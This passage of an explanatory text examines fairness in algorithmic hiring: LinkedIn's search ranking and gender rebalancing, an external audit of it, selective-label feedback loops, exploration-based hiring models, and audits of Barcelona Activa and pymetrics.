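People can be ranked without applying for anything. Recruiters who pay for LinkedIn Recruiter can search LinkedIn profiles, and the search engine, LinkedIn Talent Search, returns a ranked list of members, 25 to a page. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) cites LinkedIn's figure of more than 5.7 million users of the product at 1.1 million companies. In 2018 and 2019, LinkedIn's engineers described the system in enough detail to trace how it ranked a member.

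### From 500 million members to one page

When a recruiter searches for "software engineer" and "machine learning", the software converts these words into standard entries, here a job title and a skill. It then looks for members whose profiles match them and any other conditions, such as location. This step, called retrieval, cut more than 500 million members to a few thousand, according to *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (Ramanath, Inan et al., 2018). In the next step, called ranking, a machine-learned model scored and sorted the remaining members.

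Retrieval either keeps or drops each candidate. Those it drops get no score, so the second step cannot bring them back. For their audit, Behzad and colleagues used a language model to turn real job advertisements into searches. One search, for civil engineers, required the phrase "Bachelor's in Civil Engineering" or "BSCE". If the search engine matches such phrases exactly, it drops an engineer who wrote "B.S., Civil Engineering" for the same degree.

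Recruiters rarely notice when a search misses suitable people. In *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025), some of the 48 searches run on LinkedIn Recruiter returned nobody until the researchers pressed a button that loosened the criteria. Recruiters who get an empty list can tell that their criteria are too strict, but those who get 300 names have no sign that another 300 suitable people may be missing.

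The losses may also fall more heavily on some groups. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), men list more skills than women do, at a lower level of proficiency. A filter that only checks whether a skill is listed would then let through more men than women of the same ability.

Another problem is what the ranking score predicts. Ideally, LinkedIn would predict who will receive and accept a job offer, but Geyik, Guo and colleagues note in *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (2018) that this information may arrive late or never. The engineers therefore trained the model on accepted InMails, which are messages that recruiters send through LinkedIn and candidates answer positively. In one version of the training, they took pairs of people from the same search, one who had accepted an InMail and one who had not, and adjusted the model to score the first higher. Those who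 had not accepted included both people who had turned the recruiter down and people the recruiter had never contacted.

The probability of an accepted message is the probability that a recruiter sends one, multiplied by the probability that the candidate replies positively. Suppose recruiters who see Ida's profile message her 40% of the time, and she replies positively to 15% of the messages. Her chance of an accepted message is 6%. Recruiters message Jonas only 30% of the time, but he replies positively to 30% of the messages, so his chance is 9%. A model that estimated these chances perfectly would rank Jonas first, although recruiters prefer Ida.

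This is reasonable from the recruiter's side, because writing to people who aren't interested wastes time. But a recruiter can't tell from a single number whether Ida is low on the list because she seems less suitable or because she seems less likely to reply. The system estimates her interest from how other people behaved, so it can be wrong about her. MIT Technology Review reported that men often engage more aggressively with recruiters, which would raise their scores whatever their qualifications. For LinkedIn's search by example, where a recruiter names an ideal candidate, *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example* (2017) lists previous clicks on a candidate among the five most important features, which can carry the errors of earlier rankings into later ones.

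LinkedIn has since changed much of its software. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a new engine for LinkedIn's job and people search, in which a language model matches searches and profiles by meaning, so a profile should no longer need to contain the exact search terms. The engine still retrieves results before ranking them. LinkedIn now also offers recruiters Hiring Assistant, an AI agent that does part of their work, and announced a second version in October 2026. Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time* reports LinkedIn's claim that the agent reduces the number of profiles recruiters review by 62%. If that is right, ranking near the top matters even more than before.

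### Rebalancing the list by gender

In 2018 LinkedIn began adjusting each list after scoring so that women and men each get places in proportion to their share of the members who match the search. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) explains the method, DetGreedy (short for "deterministic greedy"). If LinkedIn infers that 40% of the members who match a search are women, women should hold about 40% of the places at every depth of the list.

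DetGreedy fills the list from the top. For the kth place, it multiplies each gender's target share by k. Rounding the result down gives the minimum number of people of that gender in the first k places, and rounding it up gives the maximum. If a gender would otherwise fall below its minimum, its highest scorer not yet on the list gets the place. If no gender would, the place goes to the highest remaining scorer from any gender still below its maximum.

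Singh and Joachims's example of six software applicants illustrates the effect. The three men scored slightly higher than the three women, and the target for each gender is half.

| Place | Minimum for each gender | Gender about to fall short | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | neither | man, 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | women | woman, 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 | neither | man, 0.79 |
| 4 | 2 | women | woman, 0.76 |
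| 5 | 2 | neither | man, 0.78 |
| 6 | 3 | women | woman, 0.75 |

Sorting by score gave the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. After DetGreedy, the men have 0.63 and the women 0.47. The women still get 25% less because DetGreedy gives every place that the minimums leave open to the remaining candidate with the highest score, who here is always a man.

To measure how far a list is from its target, Geyik and colleagues use skew:

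$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the top } k}{\text{target share of group } g}\right)$$

A skew of 0 means the group has its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. If men should hold 40% of the places but hold only 20 of the first 100, their skew is ln(0.5), or −0.69. The paper gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. MinSkew@k is the lowest skew of any group in the top k. With two groups, one has too few places whenever the other has too many, so MinSkew is never above zero. It doesn't identify which group has too few, and an average over many searches combines those with too few women and those with too few men.

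LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half got the rebalanced lists. Average MinSkew@100 was −0.259 for the ordinary lists and −0.011 for the rebalanced ones, which means the worse-off gender had roughly 77% of its target share in the ordinary lists and 99% in the rebalanced ones. The proportion of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted changed by no more than 1%, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users. As in the experiment with pinned applications, changing the order did recruiters no measurable harm, though accepted messages are only a rough measure of a good match.

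The target depends on retrieval, however, so DetGreedy can't correct retrieval errors. If 1,000 people are suitable, half of them women, and a filter keeps 400 of the men and 200 of the women, the target for women becomes one third. A list with exactly one third women then has a MinSkew of zero, although women are half of the suitable people.

Like the guarantee for skin tones described earlier, DetGreedy keeps the original order within each group, including its errors. If women's scores were less reliable than men's, women would still get their share of the places, but the wrong women would be chosen more often than the wrong men.

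### An audit from outside

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the method on its own data and found that it worked. Behzad and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, studied the rankings that recruiters see. Between December 2024 and May 2025, without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge, they ran 78 searches from New York and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches were plain job titles such as "pharmacist" or "paralegal". The other 38 came from real job advertisements and were much narrower; some returned fewer than 100 people. The researchers repeated most of the searches on five consecutive days. They never opened a profile, because LinkedIn uses such clicks to learn a recruiter's preferences.

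In nearly all the searches based on advertisements, women had a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the whole list. The gap shrank quickly further down the list and had almost disappeared after about place 75 in the researchers' charts. In the job-title searches, women were underrepresented in the early places for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, while men were underrepresented for human resources managers and interior designers.

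Behzad and colleagues then compared the lists with LinkedIn's published MinSkew of −0.011. They estimated an average MinSkew of −0.36 for the first 25 places and −0.21 for the first 100. They concluded that LinkedIn probably rebalances by gender, but less effectively at the top of the list.

The benchmark of −0.011 is very strict. DetGreedy keeps each gender within one person of its target at every depth, so its MinSkew at 100 is little more than rounding error. A fair lottery would do much worse, because random lists are rarely balanced. If half of a large pool are women and the order is random, MinSkew averages about −0.09 for the first 100 places and about −0.19 for the first 25. A value well below −0.011 suggests that the lists don't follow DetGreedy as LinkedIn described it, but it doesn't show that they are worse for women than a lottery would be. The audit's averages are also below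 the lottery values, but they include job-title searches, for which the researchers couldn't see the whole pool and had no exact target.

A better test of bias is to compare real lists with shuffled ones. Behzad and colleagues did this in an appendix, where they report women's average skew:

| | First 25 | First 50 | First 75 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-title searches | −0.253 | −0.111 | −0.109 | −0.104 |
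| Searches from advertisements | −0.144 | −0.095 | −0.093 | −0.090 |
| Shuffled lists | −0.105 | −0.089 | −0.100 | −0.072 |

Even shuffled lists have a negative average, because the logarithm weighs a shortfall more heavily than an equal surplus. Half the target share gives −0.69, while one and a half times the target gives only +0.41. Beyond the first 25 places, women did about as well as in random order. Within the first 25, they did clearly worse in the job-title searches. In the searches from advertisements, the difference from random order was 0.04, small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.39 between searches.

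The effect is modest in numbers of people. Women's share of the first 25 places was 4.3 percentage points below target in the job-title searches and 4.6 points below in the others. In the shuffled lists the shortfall was 2.7 points for women and 3.1 for men, probably because some places belonged to people whose gender the researchers didn't know. Compared with random order, women therefore lost a little under half a place on the average first page, and men gained about as much. In the searches from advertisements, women's shortfall did not shrink further down the list, although the charts suggest it should. It was 5.3 points at place 100, against 3.2 in the shuffled lists. Half a place may not matter to a given woman, but the loss is repeated very often because the system answers searches at more than a million companies.

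The shrinking gap is also weak evidence that LinkedIn rebalances by gender. One search returned 111 people, so its first 100 places leave out only 11 and must have nearly the same gender mix as the whole pool, whatever the order. The researchers did notice dips and peaks in skew at places 25, 50 and 75, where LinkedIn's pages end, so LinkedIn may adjust the ranking page by page, but they could not find out what the adjustment was.

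Behzad and colleagues used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month, because a full Recruiter licence requires an established company and costs thousands of dollars a year. Recruiter Lite returns at most 1,000 results per search and identifies only people within three steps of the account owner in LinkedIn's network, about 4.5 million by the researchers' estimate. Everyone else appears as "LinkedIn Member". If LinkedIn balances the full list and hides names afterwards, the visible part can be unbalanced even when the full list is not. The researchers therefore made their most detailed comparison of skew on the 12 searches in which less than 1% of the results were hidden. These were mostly for engineers, designers and researchers in technology, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the system ranks nurses or drivers.

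### People who drop out from one day to the next

The researchers repeated the searches and measured churn, the share of a group's members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day. The table gives average churn in the top 25 for the job-title searches.

| Days between the two lists | Women | Men | Women, shuffled lists | Men, shuffled lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 34% | 89% | 90% |
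| 2 | 65% | 59% | 89% | 89% |
| 3 | 77% | 68% | 91% | 89% |
| 4 | 81% | 73% | 89% | 90% |

For the same search, about nine of the 25 people on the first page were gone a day later, and about 19 were gone after four days. Whether a recruiter saw a particular person there therefore depended heavily on the day.

Behzad and colleagues report that women dropped out of the first 25 and the first 50 places more often than men, with a difference of about 0.07 in both cases. In the statistical model in their appendix, which allows for churn rising over time, the difference is 0.071 for the first 25 but only 0.037 for the first 50. The model shows no difference between women and men at 75 or 100, and none between racial groups at any depth.

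Churn in the real lists doubles between one day and four, so it can't come only from fresh, independent noise in each day's scores. Such noise would make the lists differ as much after one day as after four, which is what happens in the shuffled columns. Something must build up from day to day, such as updates to profiles or changes in the software's estimates of how likely people are to reply. The gap in churn between women and men therefore may not mean that women's scores are noisier.

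Hires can explain only a small part of the change in search results. To explain all of it, nine of 25 people in a typical search would have to find a job or otherwise leave the search within one day. The researchers could not check this because Recruiter Lite doesn't show who is open to work.

A more likely cause is a policy of showing new candidates. A recruiter who repeats a search usually wants people she hasn't seen, and software that moves familiar profiles down the list would produce churn that builds up over several days. A candidate who drops out because the recruiter has already seen her has had her turn and may still be on the first page for every other recruiter, whereas one who drops out because her estimated score fluctuated has lost a chance for no good reason. Running the same search from a second account that had not seen the earlier lists would help to separate the two causes.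 Behzad and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether candidates disappeared because they were hired or because the list was reshuffled, and that the overall level of churn may be a deliberate choice.

The gap between women and men could also arise even if women's scores are no noisier than men's. Suppose everyone's score changes from day to day by a random amount with the same standard deviation. A person whose score is one standard deviation above the cut-off drops below it 16% of the time, and a person a quarter of a standard deviation above it does so 40% of the time. If the women on the first page tend to rank near the bottom of it, they will drop out more often than the men. Noisier scores for women, or a rotation policy that happened to affect women more, would have the same effect.

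### Errors in the inferred groups

All these comparisons require knowing each person's group. Behzad and colleagues inferred gender from first names, mainly with US Social Security records. Two of them labelled 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and photographs, and their labels matched the automatic ones 95% of the time. Race was much harder to infer, and on 400 profiles the automatic labels for four groups matched the hand labels only 65.5% of the time. When the researchers reduced the groups to non-Hispanic White and everyone else, agreement rose to 72%, and the two human annotators agreed with each other on 88%. LinkedIn has a similar problem, since only about 6% of its US members have told it their race or ethnicity.

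Labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller than it is, because they mix the groups. Suppose women are 40% of a pool and hold 30 of the first 100 places, a skew of −0.29. If the software mislabels 5% of women as men and 5% of men as women, women appear to be 41% of the pool and 32% of the first 100, and the measured skew is −0.25. If it mislabels 28% of each group, which is roughly what 72% agreement implies, the shares become 45.6% and 41.2%, and the measured skew is −0.10, about a third of its true size.

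The researchers found no consistent pattern for race, but they consider MinSkew too unreliable for race when the labels are this noisy. They might have missed even a substantial gap.

The calculation assumes that errors are equally common in both groups and unrelated to rank, but either assumption may be wrong. Names from some countries are harder to classify, and if people with those names also tend to rank lower, the errors can create a gap where none exists or reverse a real one.

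Label errors do a different kind of damage when a company uses the labels to rebalance its lists, as LinkedIn does with gender. Suppose a pool has 400 women and 600 men, and men's scores are half a standard deviation higher on average for reasons unrelated to merit. With a 5% error rate, the software treats 30 of the men as women. These men tend to score higher than the women, so they collect near the top of the women's list. About two of the first ten people on that list are men, and women get about 8 of the first 25 places in the rebalanced ranking instead of 10. The effect weakens further down, where women get about 73 of the first 200 places instead of 80.

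This would produce a shortfall at the top that shrinks further down the ranking, even if DetGreedy worked as designed. Whether it happens at LinkedIn depends on how many members the company mislabels and how much men's and women's scores differ, and the audit measured neither. An auditor who relies on first names would also miss part of the problem wherever LinkedIn infers the wrong gender from the same names.

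## How past interviews and clicks preserve early errors

LinkedIn trained its ranking model on messages that candidates accepted, but candidates can accept only messages that recruiters send. Similarly, a firm learns how an applicant does in an interview only if it interviews her, and a job site learns whether recruiters like a profile only if they open it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine who has a label. As D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new system then come from the decisions that the system should improve.

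Outcomes are missing mostly for people with low scores. If they were missing at random, the gap would do little harm. When an applicant's score is too high, the firm interviews her and discovers the error, and the next version of the model can learn from the result. When her score is too low, she gets no interview, so the firm records no outcome that could correct it. A model that learns from its own selections therefore tends to correct its overestimates but keep its underestimates.

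### Two equal candidates, one place apart

Suppose Ida and Jonas are equally good accountants, and recruiters who read either profile contact that person 20% of the time. A job site's model has little data on them and gives Jonas a score of 0.151 and Ida 0.150. The site's developers later retrain the model on how often recruiters contacted each person per search.

1. The site lists Jonas first and Ida second in every search.
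2. Recruiters always read the first profile and read the second 63% of the time, the exposure weight used earlier.
3. Over 1,000 searches, Jonas gets about 200 contacts and Ida about 126.
4. The retrained model scores Jonas 0.200 and Ida 0.126.
5. Jonas stays first, and the next 1,000 searches produce the same result.

The gap in scores has grown from 0.001 to 0.074, although Ida and Jonas are equally good. It then stops growing because recruiters' reading habits stay the same, but the evidence for it keeps getting stronger. The gap is about 4.5 times its standard error after 1,000 searches and about 9 times after 4,000. A developer who tested the gap would correctly find that it was not due to chance, but might then wrongly conclude that Jonas was better. If Ida had started with 0.152, she would have ended up with the higher score.

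If the site shows only one name per search, Ida gets no contacts. Her score will not reach 0.20 whether the developer counts every missing contact as a rejection, which lowers it to zero, or leaves her out of the training data, which keeps it at about 0.150.

### Correcting clicks for position

When recruiters sometimes read Ida's profile, her lower position can be corrected for with a method from learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that trains search engines. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) weight each click by the inverse of the probability that the user looked at that place in the list. A contact from second place then counts as 1/0.63, or about 1.59, so Ida's 126 contacts count as 200, the same as Jonas's.

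To see why this works, take a relevant result at place $r$, which users look at with probability $p_r$. If they look, they click, and the click counts as $1/p_r$. If they don't look, nothing counts. The average is

$$p_r \cdot \frac{1}{p_r} + (1 - p_r) \cdot 0 = 1,$$

so every relevant result counts once on average, wherever it stood. The method also doesn't have to interpret a missing click, which could mean that the user disliked the result or never saw it.

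Developers must first estimate $p_r$. Joachims and colleagues do this with a small experiment that randomly moves lower results to the top and measures how much more often people click them there. Their method improved results on a working search engine. But the estimates become unstable far down a list. If recruiters reach place 40 in 2% of searches, a single contact there counts as 50.

The method also assumes that a profile's place in the ranking affects whether people read it but not what they think of it. Suppose recruiters take second place as a sign of lower quality and contact Ida 15% of the time after reading her profile, instead of 20%. The weights then bring her up to 150 contacts instead of 200.

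If nobody could have seen a person, $p_r$ is zero and there are no clicks to weight. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) call this item selection bias in *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*, and point out that the earlier corrections become biased when a system shows only the top k. According to *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020), it can also happen with a full list if the system ranks someone too low for users to reach. The same problem affects people whom a filter drops before ranking, as in LinkedIn's retrieval step.

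Oosterhuis and de Rijke solve this by dividing a person's contacts by their chance of being shown, averaged across all the lists the system might have produced. This requires the system to vary its lists. Suppose the site shows one person per search, Jonas in 90% of searches and Ida in 10%. Over 1,000 searches, Jonas gets about 180 contacts and Ida about 20. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 200 for each. Ida's figure is much less certain, with a standard error of about 40 against 13 for Jonas, but it is no longer systematically too low.

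Old records can't always replace new variation in hiring decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, argues that standard adjustments for selection often fail on this problem, even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. One reason is that if recruiters have rejected every accountant who once worked as a teacher, the records contain no results from which to estimate how such accountants would perform.

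### Interviewing people to learn about them

An employer can get the missing outcomes by interviewing some people partly because it knows little about them. This is called exploration, while choosing whoever looks best on the current evidence is called exploitation. *Hiring as Exploration*, by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman (final version in the Review of Economic Studies, 2026), compares the two.

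Li and colleagues used 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters interviewed 4,892 of these applicants, and about a tenth of the interviews led to a hire. The researchers defined quality as the probability that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed her, which can't be observed for applicants who weren't interviewed. Some hiring software avoids this problem by predicting whom recruiters would interview, or by counting everyone without an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues rejected both methods because they treat the recruiter's decision as if it were always right.

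Their supervised model is a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from an applicant's recorded characteristics. They trained it on interviews from 2016 and 2017. It is a weak predictor. Given one interviewee who got the job and one who didn't, it scores the first higher 64% of the time. They then had it choose from the 2018 and 2019 applicants in rounds of 100, selecting as many people as the recruiters had and always those with the highest estimates. They retrained it after each round.

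The exploring model starts from the same estimates but adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{p}(x) + \alpha \sqrt{(x - \bar{x})^{\top} V^{-1} (x - \bar{x})}$$

Here $x$ lists the applicant's characteristics, $\hat{p}(x)$ is her estimated chance of being hired, $\bar{x}$ is the average applicant in the training data, and $V$ measures how much the characteristics vary in that data. The bonus is large for people with unusual characteristics, especially ones that few earlier interviewees had. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1.96 so that the score would be the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Of two applicants with equal estimates, this type of rule, called an upper-confidence-bound rule, picks the one whose estimate is less certain.

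Suppose the model records only one yes-or-no characteristic for 2,600 past interviewees. If 26 of them had it, the next applicant who has it gets a bonus of 0.38. If 260 had it, the bonus is 0.12. An applicant without it gets about 0.01 or less in either case. The bonus shrinks as the company interviews more people with the characteristic, and the next such applicant's score then depends on how those interviews turned out.

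### Estimating results for people without interviews

Neither model ever ran at the company, so many of the people they chose had never had an interview. To estimate how these people would have done, Li and colleagues used the same kind of weighting as the click correction, with the chance of an interview in place of the chance that someone looks. If recruiters interview 5% of the applicants with a given set of characteristics, each interviewee of that kind stands for 20 applicants. The estimated share of a model's choices that the company would hire is

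$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \frac{Y_i}{p_i},$$

where the sum covers the interviewees whom the model would also have chosen, $Y_i$ is 1 if the company hired person $i$ and 0 if not, $p_i$ is that person's chance of an interview, and $n$ is the number of people the model chose.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
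| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants in the test period. Their share was less than a third of that among the people the supervised model chose, and nearly twice that 13% among those the exploring model chose. Both models chose people who were far more likely to get the job than those the recruiters chose. The exploring model's choices were somewhat less likely to get it than the supervised model's, as expected, because the exploring model uses some interviews to gather information.

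The estimates assume that recruiters noticed nothing important that the data leave out. This is plausible, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly standardised entries, although they could see the name of a university where the data recorded only its rank. Li and colleagues could also test the assumption, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The few applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better in interviews than those let through by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting hidden talent.

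Two other comparisons do not use the weighting. The researchers looked at the half of actual interviewees that each method ranked highest. The company hired 17% of the people whom only the supervised model placed in the top half, and 7% of those whom only the recruiters' pattern of choices placed there. The exploring model did about as well as the supervised one.

They also looked at borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. The company hired 8.5% of those the exploring model scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for better hiring comes mainly from the first two methods.

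None of these methods shows who would have done the job well. If the company's interviewers were prejudiced, both models would have learned to predict prejudiced decisions. The researchers had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Recruiters had been less likely to favour those who later got top ratings, but 180 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### What the bonus rewards

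The exploration bonus favors applicants who are unusual in the data, whether or not they are disadvantaged. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's data, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Being Asian had lowered an applicant's bonus because most applicants were Asian, but once race was removed, Asian applicants' less common education and work histories made them look distinctive. Without the demographic data, the model still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, and its estimated yield fell only slightly.

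The researchers also tried giving the supervised model a quota, so that its choices matched the mix of applicants. Its estimated yield dropped to about 10%. They applied the quota to every round of 100 applicants, which forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant per round, whether the round contained several strong ones or none. A quota over a longer period might have reduced the yield less.

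In a simulation, Li and colleagues used the real applicants but assumed that Black applicants became steadily better during the test period, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model quickly selected more of them, at first because its estimates for them were uncertain and later because they did well. The supervised model detected the improvement much later, because it had been selecting few Black applicants and so had few results to learn from.

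With the real data, neither model visibly learned anything in 16 months, partly because the researchers could add an outcome only when the company had interviewed the person. If a model picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from only those five. The supervised model's advantage shrank, and the two models' yields were about equal at the end, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure of a trend.

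Li and colleagues found no report of a company that hires this way. One reason may be that an employer pays for exploration while others get much of the benefit. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and published evaluations of their work that any employer could read. These workers then had considerably more success in finding other jobs.

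An employer can also explore on a smaller scale. Ranking by Thompson sampling does some of this as a side effect, because people with uncertain scores are sometimes ranked high by chance. The prototype by Nair and colleagues shows a main list and a second table of the candidates whose simulated ranks vary most, and lets the recruiter choose how many of these to see.

### Whether recruiters repair the list

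A recruiter could break the loop by reading further down and noticing someone the software underrated. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how often people do this. They asked 1,079 online workers to act as employers and pick four people, in order, from lists of ten taken from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with errands and moving. All ten fitted on one page. Each entry showed the person's number of completed tasks, percentage of positive reviews and a reliability figure.

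Some participants saw candidates in TaskRabbit's order, others in a random order, and others in an order rebalanced by DetGreedy, the method LinkedIn adopted. Moving a candidate about three places down the list roughly halved the odds of being the first choice, after controlling for the candidate's visible record, but cut the odds of being one of the four candidates chosen by only about a fifth.

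Each list had three women, mostly in the lower half of TaskRabbit's order. The table shows the percentage of first choices that went to women, averaged over three kinds of job.

| What the list looked like | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men had completed far more tasks | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Women's records were as good or better | 36 | 47 | 56 |
| Hardly anyone had completed a task | 5 | 9 | 14 |

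In the second list, the woman in sixth place had completed the most tasks, and many participants found her. Participants corrected much of the error in the order, though women still got fewer first choices than under a random order. They corrected less of it when the records gave them little useful information, as in the third list, and software also has the least evidence for its order in those cases.

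The participants were not recruiters. The researchers had told them that the algorithm used full résumés they could not see, so it was partly reasonable for them to follow its ranking. A recruiter who thinks the software uses more information than the profile shows has the same reason to follow it.

*BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, people chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. 90% was the highest figure, so the typical effect was smaller.

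Overriding the software doesn't necessarily help either. *Hiring as Exploration* cites a 2017 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which firms got worse results when managers made exceptions to an algorithm's suggestions.

Recruiters correct errors more reliably when they get new information about the candidates. In the field experiment in *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters saw only résumés, while others also saw a report on an AI's interview of each applicant. The second group's choices were much more likely to pass a blind final interview. Among finalists whose résumé scores were below the maximum for the role, 62% of the second group's choices had at least mid-level ratings on all three technical skills, compared with 32% of the first group's. Yet the second group's choices had résumé scores about six points lower on average, so the report had helped recruiters find people whom those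 scores underrated.

### An audit of Barcelona's employment agency

These experiments each cover one step in hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is an audit that follows candidates through a whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency. The agency's job service uses search software from TalentClue to match registered job seekers with vacancies. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022, and divides the process into seven stages.

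| Stage | What the agency cannot check |
|---|---|
| 1. An employer sends a vacancy | Whether the requirements exclude people needlessly |
| 2. The agency gives it to one analyst | Whether analysts decide alike |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Which terms the analyst used |
| 4. The analyst searches TalentClue | How the software matches and ranks, and which filters the analyst set |
| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | Who was left out |
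| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | Why each person is on it or not |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Most of the results |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so an audit of the totals would have found nothing wrong. The hiring figure comes from incomplete records because the agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers. The disparities appeared in shortlisting. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio was 0.83 for higher-paid jobs and 1.01 for lower-paid ones. It was 0.76 for full-time jobs, while for part-time jobs analysts shortlisted women at a slightly higher rate than men.

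The same drop appears between the people a search matched and the people shortlisted. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the people matched and 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share also fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare and did not change significantly in the remaining fifteen.

The drop does not show that the analysts were biased, because the data don't include candidates' skills or work experience. The women matched with architecture jobs may have had less of the required experience, or TalentClue may have ranked them lower on the analyst's screen. Galdón-Clavell concludes that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the software and the analysts. Candidates with degrees were about 40% less likely to reach a shortlist than people who had only finished secondary school, and more of them were women, so some of the gap may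 come from a preference against overqualified people.

Shortlisting is also the first stage at which the agency's records allow a comparison. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody records when they do so or whom a search leaves out, so searches could have produced a larger disparity that the records don't show. People aged 55 and over, who are 15.6% of the city's labour force, don't appear in the data. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset.

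The data support even fewer conclusions about the smallest groups. Only 285 entries belong to non-binary candidates. Analysts shortlisted ten of these (3.5%), compared with 34 at the rate for men. The agency forwarded none of them to an employer, but it forwarded only about one in 200 Spanish candidates, and at that rate it would have forwarded just one or two.

The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would have halved the gap. But the gap also shrank relative to the overall rate, from about 36% of it to about 14%. The reason is unknown, since the agency recorded no change to the process that would explain it.

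## One vendor scoring applicants for many employers

An applicant whom one employer's software underrates can try another employer, but this helps less if both use the same vendor. Researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture when many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied this problem using records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics gave the researchers the data and had no right to veto their findings. The company now belongs to Harver, according to General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*.

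### From games to a recommendation

Employers sent their applicants to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. The software turned each person's play into a long list of features.

To build a model for a position, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that job play the games. Their results were the positive examples, and random profiles from the pymetrics database were the negative ones. The model learned to tell the two apart and scored each applicant between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and one below it meant "do not recommend", though some employers preferred three or five grades. On average, 41.8% of applicants were not recommended. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection,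 although they could not see what employers did next.

The score measures how closely an applicant's play resembles that of the chosen employees, not how well the applicant would do the job. The training data contained no examples of people who had done the job badly. If a firm's accountants are cautious players because the firm has always recruited from one university, the model will reward caution. With so few employees, chance matters too. Suppose that 50 accountants are no different from anyone else and the software compares them with the database on 100 unrelated features. About five features will still show a statistically significant difference by the usual test, and a model could favor applicants because of them.

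The software also stored each applicant's results and reused them for any position they applied to through pymetrics in the next 330 days. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. If an applicant played the games on 10 January with a bad cold, the cold could count against them until 6 December. If each employer had tested them on a different day, the cold would have affected only one of the tests.

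### The independence baseline

Some people would get no recommendation anywhere even if every verdict were independent of the others. To estimate how many, Bommasani and colleagues used each position's recommendation rate, $s_j$. Suppose Ida applies to three positions that recommend 40%, 60% and 70% of their applicants. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that all three reject her is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 7.2%. For a group of $N$ people who each applied to $k$ positions, the baseline is the average of these chances:

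$$P_{\text{baseline}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j \in J_i} (1 - s_j),$$

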